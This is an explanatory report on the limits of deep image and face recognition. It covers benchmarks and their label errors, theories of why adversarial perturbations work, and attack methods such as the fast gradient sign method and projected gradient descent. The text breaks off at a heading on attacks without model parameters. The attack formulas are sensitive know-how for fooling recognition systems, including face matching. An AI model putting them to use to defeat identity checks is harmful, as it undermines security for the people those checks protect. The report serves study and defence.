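# Limits of deep image and face recognition under adversarial inputs, pose change and low resolution

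## How image and face recognition work and how their accuracy is measured

Image recognition software automatically names what a picture shows, such as a dog, a truck or a stop sign. Face recognition is narrower: it identifies whose face a picture shows, or whether two pictures show the same person. Phones use face recognition to unlock, airports to check travellers against their passports, and police forces to search for suspects. Since the early 2010s, the leading systems for both tasks have been deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure sets these parameters from labelled examples.

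Deep networks for image and face recognition make very few mistakes on standard test photographs. They make many more when someone has altered the image to mislead them, when the photograph shows the subject from an unusual angle, or when the image has too few pixels. To judge these failures, readers need to know something about what the networks compute and how their accuracy is measured.

### From pixels to a named object

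A colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three values between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. A picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers. A classifier takes such a list and returns one probability for each class in a fixed set. Convolutional networks do this by passing small filters across the image, then across the results, layer upon layer. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into patches and weigh each patch against all the others. Either way, the last stage but one is a shorter list of numbers, $z$, that summarises the image. For every class $j$ the network stores a list of weights $W_j$ and an offset $b_j$, and a formula known as softmax turns the summary into probabilities:

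$$p_j = \frac{\exp(W_j^T z + b_j)}{\sum_k \exp(W_k^T z + b_k)}$$

If the classes cat, dog and truck score 4, 2 and 1, softmax converts those scores into probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability. Training measures how far the correct label's probability falls short of 1, uses calculus to work out how a tiny change in each parameter would alter that shortfall, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Attackers can use the same calculus to work out how a tiny change in each pixel would alter the shortfall.

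Softmax divides 100% among the listed classes whatever the picture shows, so a classifier with only three classes, none of them for teapots, will still put a photograph of a teapot into one of them. The usual measure of success is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images for which the top class matches the label. It doesn't cover images that belong to none of the classes.

### From a face to a match

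A face recognition system has to deal with people who were not in its training data, so a fixed set of classes does not suit it. The survey by Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, describes the usual alternative. A detector first finds the face in the picture. An alignment step locates the eyes, nose and mouth and shifts the face so that they sit in standard positions, commonly in a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. A network then computes an embedding, a list of typically 512 numbers. The similarity score for two faces is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which runs from −1 to 1.

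The network learns to produce useful embeddings by training as a classifier whose classes are the people in the training set. Developers then remove the final layer and keep the embedding. Most also make the training task harder on purpose. The popular ArcFace method adds a fixed margin to the angle between a face's embedding and the vector for its correct class, so the network reaches a low error only if it places photographs of the same person close together. Developers hope that photographs of people outside the training set will group in the same way.

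The system declares a match if the score is at or above a threshold. In an invented example of ten comparisons, five pairs show the same person and score 0.82, 0.74, 0.66, 0.51 and 0.38. The other five show different people and score 0.55, 0.42, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Different-person pairs accepted | False match rate | Same-person pairs rejected | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
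| 0.30 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.45 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Raising the threshold removes false matches but adds false non-matches. No setting removes both, because the scores for same-person and different-person pairs overlap. Accuracy alone doesn't show this trade-off. The system gets eight pairs out of ten right at both 0.45 and 0.60, but it lets a stranger through only at 0.45. Testers therefore usually fix the false match rate first and report the resulting false non-match rate. According to *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026), deployed systems run at false match rates of one in a million or lower.

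Face verification compares two images to check whether they show the same person (1:1). Identification searches for one person among many (1:N) by comparing the image in question, the probe, with every face in a gallery of enrolled images. If the person is certain to be in the gallery, the system only needs to rank the candidates, and the usual measure is rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches that put the right person first. With a watchlist, a gallery of people being sought, most passers-by are not enrolled, so the system must also be able to return no match. Its errors are then measured by the false positive identification rate, the share of unenrolled people who trigger a match, and the false negative identification rate, the share of enrolled people it misses.

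Searches are harder than single comparisons, mostly because each search makes many comparisons, and any of them can produce a false match. If comparisons were independent, a search of $N$ enrolled strangers at a false match rate $p$ would produce at least one false match with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For a rate of one in a million and a gallery of a million, that is 63%. Real comparisons are not independent, but false matches still become more likely as the gallery grows. Kim and colleagues added 10,000 outsiders to the 202-person gallery of a surveillance video benchmark. Rank-1 accuracy fell from 62.0% to 48.4%, with the model and the probes unchanged.

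### Three test sets

Much of the research relies on a few public image collections, of which CIFAR-10 has the smallest pictures. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Krizhevsky and two colleagues drew them from a collection of 80 million thumbnails that other researchers had gathered by searching the internet for nouns. Experiments on such small images need little computation, which matters for attacks and defences that run each picture through the network many times.

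ImageNet is far larger. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, searched for each on Flickr and other sites, and paid crowd workers to check the results. "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always refers to accuracy on a subset made for an annual contest, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The subset has 1,000 classes, and its 2012 edition contains 1,431,167 images with one label each. The photographs average roughly 470 by 390 pixels, and many networks take them shrunk and cropped to 224 by 224. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the 1,000 classes a rather skewed subset of the full hierarchy, so accuracy on them doesn't measure accuracy on objects in general.

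The long-standing test for face recognition is Labeled Faces in the Wild, which Huang, Ramesh and colleagues published in 2007. It contains 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, taken from news articles on the web and sized at 250 by 250 pixels. Only 1,680 of them appear in more than one photograph. In the standard task, called verification, a system judges whether two photographs show the same person. It is tested on 6,000 pairs, half of which match, and its score is the share it gets right.

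"In the wild" meant that nobody had posed the pictures for a face recognition study, but they still differed from security footage. News photographs mostly show politicians, athletes and entertainers, in focus and in decent light, often looking towards a photographer. Huang and colleagues made the set easier still by keeping only faces that an automatic detector had found, which they noted left few side views, few views from above or below, and little extreme lighting. Ceiling-mounted cameras often produce such views and lighting, and faces captured at a distance are also blurred and contain few pixels.

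The different-person pairs are also easy, since the makers drew them at random, and two random people tend to differ in sex, age or hair. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) reports an average age gap of 4.94 years in same-person pairs and 14.85 years in different-person pairs, so age alone gives a clue. The curators warn on the Labeled Faces in the Wild home page that few images in the set have extreme pose, poor lighting or low resolution, that verification results are weak evidence of performance in 1:N search, and that nobody should treat the set as a thorough vetting of a commercial product.

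### Scores near the ceiling

The best scores on all three sets are now so high that faults in the tests themselves account for much of the remaining error. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested 103 publicly released classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and the best reached 88.6% accuracy. Judged against a recent relabelling by people, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, as are 61% of the labels on images that all 66 conventionally trained classifiers missed. Estimates vary with what counts as a fault; *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) cites around 20%. On CIFAR-10, published error rates had reached 0.5% by 2021. Guo counts a CIFAR-10 label as wrong if most human voters chose another class, which is true of 0.8% of the test labels. Since this exceeds the lowest error rate, the best networks must be agreeing with some labels that most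 people reject.

Kim and colleagues report 99.83% accuracy for a widely used network on Labeled Faces in the Wild, or about ten mistakes in 6,000 pairs. The curators' list of errors in the dataset includes at least six pairs labeled as the same person that show two different people.

Overlap between training and test data is another reason to discount the face score. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 46.93% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild also appear in a common training set. The overlap changed plain accuracy by at most about one percentage point on Labeled Faces in the Wild and related test sets, but its effect grows at strict thresholds. Training pushes the embeddings of different people in the training data apart, so pairs of them rarely score high in testing, and a lower threshold seems safe. On a harder benchmark, IJB-C, Dai and colleagues removed the people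 who also appeared in the training data, without changing the model. The false non-match rate rose by a factor of 3.6 at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and by a factor of 13.9 at one in a million. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. The 13.9 figure is less reliable, because the same team estimates that IJB-C has only about 2.7 million effectively independent comparisons between different people, which would produce fewer than three expected false matches at that rate.

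Labeled Faces in the Wild is also too small to measure the false match rates that matter in deployment. By a common rule of thumb, a test should be large enough to expect at least ten errors at the rate being reported. With 3,000 different-person pairs, the dataset cannot support claims about false match rates below one in 300, and the rates that matter in deployment are thousands of times smaller.

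### Adversarial inputs, pose and resolution

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for people to notice, computed to make a model give a wrong output. Whether a system withstands it depends on what the attacker may do, so a careful experiment starts with a threat model, which defines what the attacker may change, by how much, and what they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker lacks that access but may be able to submit images and see the outputs.

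The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the threat model allows. Researchers most often measure it in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. A budget of 8/255 lets every value move by at most 8 steps out of 255. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the accuracy that remains under attack is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

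An image counts as correct only if no permitted change $\delta$ makes the classifier mislabel it. Testing every change is infeasible, since even a CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ variants within a budget of 8/255, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and report the share of images still classified correctly as robust accuracy. This figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack could find changes that earlier ones missed.

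Pose change and low resolution usually occur without anyone trying to fool the model. A pose change puts the object or face at an angle to the camera that was rare in the training data. Low resolution leaves too few pixels on the subject; for faces, it is usually measured by the interpupillary distance, the number of pixels between the centres of the eyes. Both are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is later used on. Average accuracy at a given angle or size is the natural measure, since nobody has searched for the worst case. A person can turn away from a camera on purpose, but that takes no computation or knowledge of the model.

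A bad angle or a blurred image often lowers a face system's same-person scores. If a poor camera lowered each of the five invented same-person scores above by 0.2, a system with a threshold of 0.60 would reject four of the five pairs instead of two.

Progress on one of these problems may not help with the others. Turning a head by 45 degrees changes many of the face's pixel values by far more than 8 steps, so a defence that works for every change within that budget may still fail on the turned head. Training on turned heads likewise does not guarantee robustness to computed perturbations. Low resolution is a different problem because the detail is missing. A face of 20 by 16 pixels has about a fortieth of the pixels in a standard 112 by 112 crop. Enlarging it does not restore the lost information, and training can only improve the model's guess at it.

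### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theorem can prove that a weakness must arise under certain assumptions, but real photographs may not satisfy them. A successful laboratory attack proves that a model fails under the stated threat model, but does not show how often anyone would succeed outside the laboratory. It is harder to show that a defence works, because one that withstands the known attacks may still fail against a new one, unless a proof covers every change the threat model allows.

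Experiments that vary only the angle or only the resolution can show that this change caused a loss of accuracy, but they often rely on artificial images. Comparisons across many models use more natural images and show which kinds of model stay more accurate. They give little evidence of why, because models that differ in size usually also differ in training data and method.

How to interpret a commercial product's accuracy depends heavily on who ran the test. Kim and colleagues distinguish developers' own scores on public benchmarks from tests that an outside body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs on images the developers cannot obtain. They also separate both from trials in a working setting such as a boarding gate, where lighting and camera placement also affect the results. Police records can document what happened to particular people after a match,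 including wrongful arrests, but they cannot yield an error rate without a count of all searches and their outcomes.

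## Theories of why tiny changes to an image alter the output

It seems safe to assume that a network which recognises a photograph will also recognise a copy that looks identical. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that it often won't. They took an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, chose a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ return that label:

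$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^n$$

The size $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Finding the smallest change that works is too hard, so the researchers settled for a small one. They found one for every image on every network they studied. For AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, the typical change per pixel value was about 0.0065, or less than two steps out of 255.

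Random noise does much less damage than changes computed to cause errors. On MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Computed changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Changes computed for one small network also made another misclassify 20.3% of the images, while larger random noise caused it no errors. Some even caused errors in networks trained on entirely separate images.

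Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits. That would explain why random noise is harmless. The theory less easily explains why networks trained on different data would have pockets in the same places.

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause is much simpler. Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Adding a change $\eta$ to the image alters the score by $w^T\eta$:

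$$w^T(x+\eta)=w^Tx+w^T\eta$$

Suppose no value may move by more than ε. The attacker raises the score most by moving every value the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, so that $\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every product in the sum is then positive, and the score shifts by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\, a\, n$$

where $a$ is the average size of a weight. The budget ε stays fixed as images get larger, but the shift grows with the number of inputs. With a budget of 8/255 and weights that all have size 0.01, the figures for a CIFAR-10 image and a 224 by 224 colour image are:

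| Pixel values | Shift with signs matched to the weights | Typical shift with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.96 | 0.017 |
| 150,528 | 47.2 | 0.12 |

Random changes mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of $n$. The example favors the attacker by keeping the weights the same size in the larger image. If the weights shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the matched shift still rises from 0.96, but to 6.7 instead of 47.2.

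Deep networks are not linear, but designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the whole network as linear near a given image. Let $J(\theta,x,y)$ be the training error for parameters $\theta$, image $x$ and correct label $y$. Its slope with respect to each pixel value takes the place of the weight, which gives the fast gradient sign method:

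$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

The fast gradient sign method alters an image in a single step, using one slope calculation. On a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, where the method is exact, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget (the most any pixel may change) of 0.25. It also made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range, which is visible, though people can still read the digits. On ImageNet, a budget of 0.007 changed the label of a photograph. The same method works on a face recognition network if the attacker uses the slope of the similarity score.

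The linear account could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If the direction of the change matters more than the exact point it reaches, then networks that learn similar weights will share weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear one both misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The deep network's agreement with a network of bell-shaped units, which responds far less linearly, was 54.3%.

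*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted, but argued instead that overfitting tilts the boundary between classes until it passes close to the data. Later measurements also count against the strict form of the linear explanation. Many networks are made of flat pieces joined at creases, and if such a network is linear around an image, the image and its fast-gradient-sign version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, with more creases in the attack direction than in a random one. The slope at the image could still be a useful guide for the length of the step, since a surface can have many creases and still slope steadily. But attacks that recalculate the slope after each of many small steps are stronger than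 a single step, which would not happen if the network were linear over the whole range of allowed changes.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

The linear argument does not explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, and that training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps it predict the label.

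They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

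A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small change to the image can make it indicate the wrong one. The shape of a dog's ears is probably robust to small changes, because they can't remove the ears. A faint texture across the whole picture may predict "dog" just as well, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change.

To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary network would assign it to some other class, then relabelled it as that class. The changes were small, with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, so to a person the new training set looks mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. They trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

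In a stricter version, every image of a class was given the label of the next class in the list. The visible content was now consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned from it would get almost every clean test image wrong. Instead, the trained network classified 43.7% of them correctly, so it must have learned something from the tiny changes that also holds for real images. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples come only from overfitting.

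Another experiment aimed to remove the fragile patterns from the training images. The images were rebuilt to keep only the information used by a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images generated throughout the process. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 21.9% on images attacked within a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Accuracy under the same attack was 0% after ordinary training on the original images and 70.9% after adversarial training. The choice of training images therefore accounts for some of the weakness, although the rebuilt images gave less than a third of the accuracy under attack that adversarial training achieved.

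Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information leaks into the version with random labels, which could account for a small part of the 63.3%. Leakage can't explain the 43.7%, because it would lower that score. Goh also showed that the formal definition includes odd cases, such as a robust feature mixed with useless noise. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that a network trained on such mixtures would not have learned to classify clean images.

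Preetum Nakkiran's objection limits the theory more, because it shows that some adversarial examples are simply faults in one model. Nakkiran constructed examples that do not transfer to other networks and teach a new network nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their account doesn't exclude other causes. Their experiments show that useful, fragile patterns exist, but don't measure how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability comes from them.

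It is also unclear how alien these patterns are to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay, cites experiments in which people guessed the machine's label at rates well above chance for most of the adversarial images tested. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples in its title to superposition, in which a network holds more features than it has separate units to hold them.

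### What high-dimensional geometry proves

Other results concern the number of dimensions rather than what networks learn. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) replaced images with points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and had a network classify which sphere each point was on. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

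They proved that this closeness is unavoidable for any classifier that makes some errors. If it gets a share $p$ of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For 99% accuracy this is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.04 in 3,072. The errors stay furthest from everything else when they form a single cap around a pole. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost that far.

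The proof assumes that the data is spread evenly over a sphere and that the classifier's error rate is above zero. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the bound to other distributions, but the bound still does not apply to classifiers that make no errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained such a classifier using a simpler network suited to spheres and an unlimited supply of data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another construction that resists attack.

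Real images don't seem to be near this limit. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error region that contained 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to the region was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, so the geometry of the digits would allow far more robustness than the network had.

A theorem by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, covers images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let $U$ be the highest density of that class's images anywhere in the cube, relative to an even spread. Then a random image of the class is either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance ε of a misclassified point, with probability at least

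$$1-U\,\frac{\exp(-2\pi\varepsilon^2)}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

For $U=1$ and ε = 1 the guarantee is 99.97%, even though ε is small compared with the 55-unit diagonal of a 3,072-dimensional cube. But $U=1$ describes random static. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, which confines the images to a tiny part of the cube and makes $U$ enormous. At ε = 1 the guarantee disappears once $U$ passes about 3,400, and a class spread evenly over half the range of each pixel value would have $U=2^{3072}$.

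For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even when $U=1$, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues have a tighter version for classes that occupy a very small part of the cube, but it also depends on $U$, which nobody knows for real photographs.

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that extra dimensions alone do not reduce robustness. Replacing every MNIST pixel with a block of identical pixels multiplies the number of dimensions, but the best achievable robustness, relative to the size of the image, stays the same. CIFAR-10 images have about as many values as MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, but networks trained on CIFAR-10 are much easier to fool. The researchers attribute this difference to the greater variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class.

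### A proved conflict between accuracy and robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that in some problems no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however much training data it has. Their example has two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. One strong input equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the $d$ weak inputs follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ here is a small constant. A single weak input is almost useless for predicting the class, but with $\eta=3/\sqrt{d}$ the average of all $d$ gives the right class more than 99% of the time.

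An attacker who can move every input by $2\eta$ turns the mean of the weak inputs from $\eta y$ into $-\eta y$. With 3,072 weak inputs this takes a budget of only 0.11. The theorem states that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

If $p=0.95$, the strong input is wrong in 5% of cases. A classifier with 99% accuracy errs in only 1% of all cases, so it must follow the weak inputs in at least four-fifths of that 5%. Attacking a case in which the strong input is right makes it look exactly like a natural member of the other class whose strong input is wrong, so the classifier will usually assign it to that class. Its robust accuracy can't exceed 19%. A classifier that used only the strong input would be 95% accurate with or without the attack.

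The conflict depends on no robust input always indicating the correct class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether image classes overlap in this way. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one colour value, while the usual limit on adversarial changes is 0.031 per value. If classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands every change up to $r$. Here $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit.

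This counters the claim that the conflict is inevitable on such data, although Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a finite set of pictures and that images outside it could be closer together. The proof also does not provide a usable classifier, because it requires the distance to every image a class could contain. Tsipras and colleagues had already allowed that an accurate and robust classifier might exist for a given benchmark. They argued that current networks might still get some of their accuracy from fragile patterns, and would lose that accuracy if training removed those patterns.

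*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises a different problem. By its definition, the altered inputs in the theorem are not proper adversarial examples, because with the numbers above they nearly always fit the opposite class better than their own. By contrast, a photograph of a dog altered by 8/255 still plainly shows a dog.

### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

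In the newest of these accounts, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli consider all the images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with a probability above 0.9. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. It includes images that no camera would ever take.

To sample the set, they start from an image of pure random noise and repeatedly adjust its pixels in the direction that raises the probability of "cat", resetting any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. They stop when the probability passes 0.9, then start again from fresh noise, collecting up to a million images. To see how widely the images spread, they calculate the variance $\lambda_j$ along each of the main directions and combine these into the participation ratio:

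$$\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

If the variance is equal in $k$ directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is $k$. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, and about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The network's samples look like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the "cat" set fills so much of image space that every picture of a dog lies close to it.

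They then compared 18 public CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. More robust networks had lower ratios, down to about 250 for the best, and random noise lay further from their class sets. In a few of the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks, some samples looked recognisably like horses, dogs or deer. A smaller comparison on ImageNet showed the same trend.

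The correlation could have other causes. The networks also differed in design and training, and adversarial training might lower the ratio and improve robustness without one causing the other. No experiment in the study lowered the ratio directly to test whether robustness would improve. The correlation is also loose. One network reached 43.2% robust accuracy while its ratio for frogs was still 3,016.

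Because of the sampling method, the dimension and the distance from noise are not independent evidence. Random noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072. If a small change is enough for a network to classify noise as a cat, the samples will stay close to noise and their ratio will almost automatically be high. The 0.9 threshold also selects unusually confident cases from robust networks, which typically give correctly classified photographs a probability of 60% to 70%, while standard networks often give them 95% or more.

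Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a simplified model in which the class set is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to 3,072, its squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. But an attack that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only 3, so in the model it usually can't reach even the full-dimensional set. The model shows that distance can fall as dimension rises, but not that it falls far enough to produce adversarial examples.

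### Which accounts fit together, and what they predict about defences

The linear account and the fragile-pattern account are compatible, and both apply to the data of Tsipras and colleagues. In their data, training gives weight to thousands of weak inputs because together they predict the label, and an attacker can change the output by shifting each one slightly. The high dimension that Salvatore and colleagues measured could result from the same process, since a network that adds up many faint patterns may accept images with no visible object in them. Salvatore and colleagues consider high dimension a rival explanation because, they argue, ignoring certain patterns would not by itself shrink the whole set of accepted images. No experiment has yet distinguished between the two views.

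The theories differ most in what they imply for defence. If near-linearity is the main problem, less linear networks should resist attacks better, while averaging several ordinary networks should help little. Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the second prediction by showing that twelve networks averaged together still misclassified 91.1% of attacked digits. Ilyas and colleagues point to later evidence that less linear classifiers are no more robust, which counts against the first prediction.

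The fragile-pattern account implies that a defence has to stop the network from using patterns that help on clean images. That should reduce accuracy somewhat and require more training data, since each image then offers less usable information. Keeping a network's parameters secret should give little protection, because an attacker can train a substitute that learns the same patterns. According to the trade-off theorem, part of the accuracy loss will remain whatever the method, but Yang and colleagues expect better training to remove the loss, at least on the benchmarks they measured.

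Taken literally, the sphere theorem implies that a network can become more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors. On real images, however, adversarial training has made networks more robust without lowering their clean error rate. The cube theorem leaves open a hard limit on robustness for varied, complex images but doesn't establish where it is. Salvatore and colleagues make the most direct prediction, that a network can't become fully robust unless the dimension of its class sets shrinks towards that of real photographs. Training a network to reduce this dimension, without showing it any attacked images, would test whether high dimension causes the vulnerability or is only a symptom of it.

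## Attack experiments on undefended systems, digital and physical

Whatever makes networks fragile, an attacker still has to find a harmful change among an enormous number of permitted ones. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which splits the fast gradient sign step into many small steps and recalculates the slope before each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

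$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^t,y)\right)\right)$$

Here $J$ is again the training error, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one.

The search usually starts at a random point within the budget. For example, with a budget of 8, a colour value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. If it starts at 117 and its slope stays positive, steps of 2 bring it to 127 after five steps. The sixth would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move like this at once, and a value turns back if its slope changes sign along the way, which isn't possible with a single large step.

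An attacker can restart the search from many random points and needs only one success. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of several test images. They found many separate peaks in the error within the budget, all of similar height. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but accepted that a few higher, isolated peaks might exist.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that one step is enough to make an ordinary network misread most digits. Extra steps matter more against networks that are partly resistant to attack. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on attacked images kept 56.1% accuracy against one step, 50.0% against seven and 45.8% against twenty. Testing it with one step alone would have overstated its robustness by at least ten points.

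### Choosing what to maximise

PGD can also fail for a numerical reason. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces one such failure to the training error, whose slope shrinks as the correct class's probability approaches 1. Suppose a network gives cat, dog and truck the scores 4, 2 and 1. Multiplying all its scores by 100 doesn't change which class the network picks for any image, but the computer now rounds the probability of "cat" to exactly 1. Every slope then comes out as zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 classifier with nearly this fault, and dividing its scores by a constant made the attack work much better.

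Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed attacks that work on the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. In the form that later researchers combine with PGD, the quantity to maximise is

$$\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $y$ is the correct class. It is negative while the correct class leads and turns positive as soon as another class overtakes it. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, as Szegedy and colleagues had done, instead of working within a fixed budget. In their most extreme example they made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves a colour value by one step out of 255.

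The size of the Carlini-Wagner loss still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, which cancels the scale:

| Scores for cat, dog, truck | Probability of cat | Carlini-Wagner loss | Loss after dividing by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 84% | −2 | −0.67 |
| 400, 200, 100 | 100% after rounding | −200 | −0.67 |

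The choice of loss noticeably affects an attack's results. Croce and Hein ran one search procedure on 43 networks trained to resist small changes. The networks kept 54.0% accuracy on average when the attack used the ordinary training error, 49.5% with the Carlini-Wagner loss, and 48.5% with the rescaled version.

### Attacks without the model's parameters

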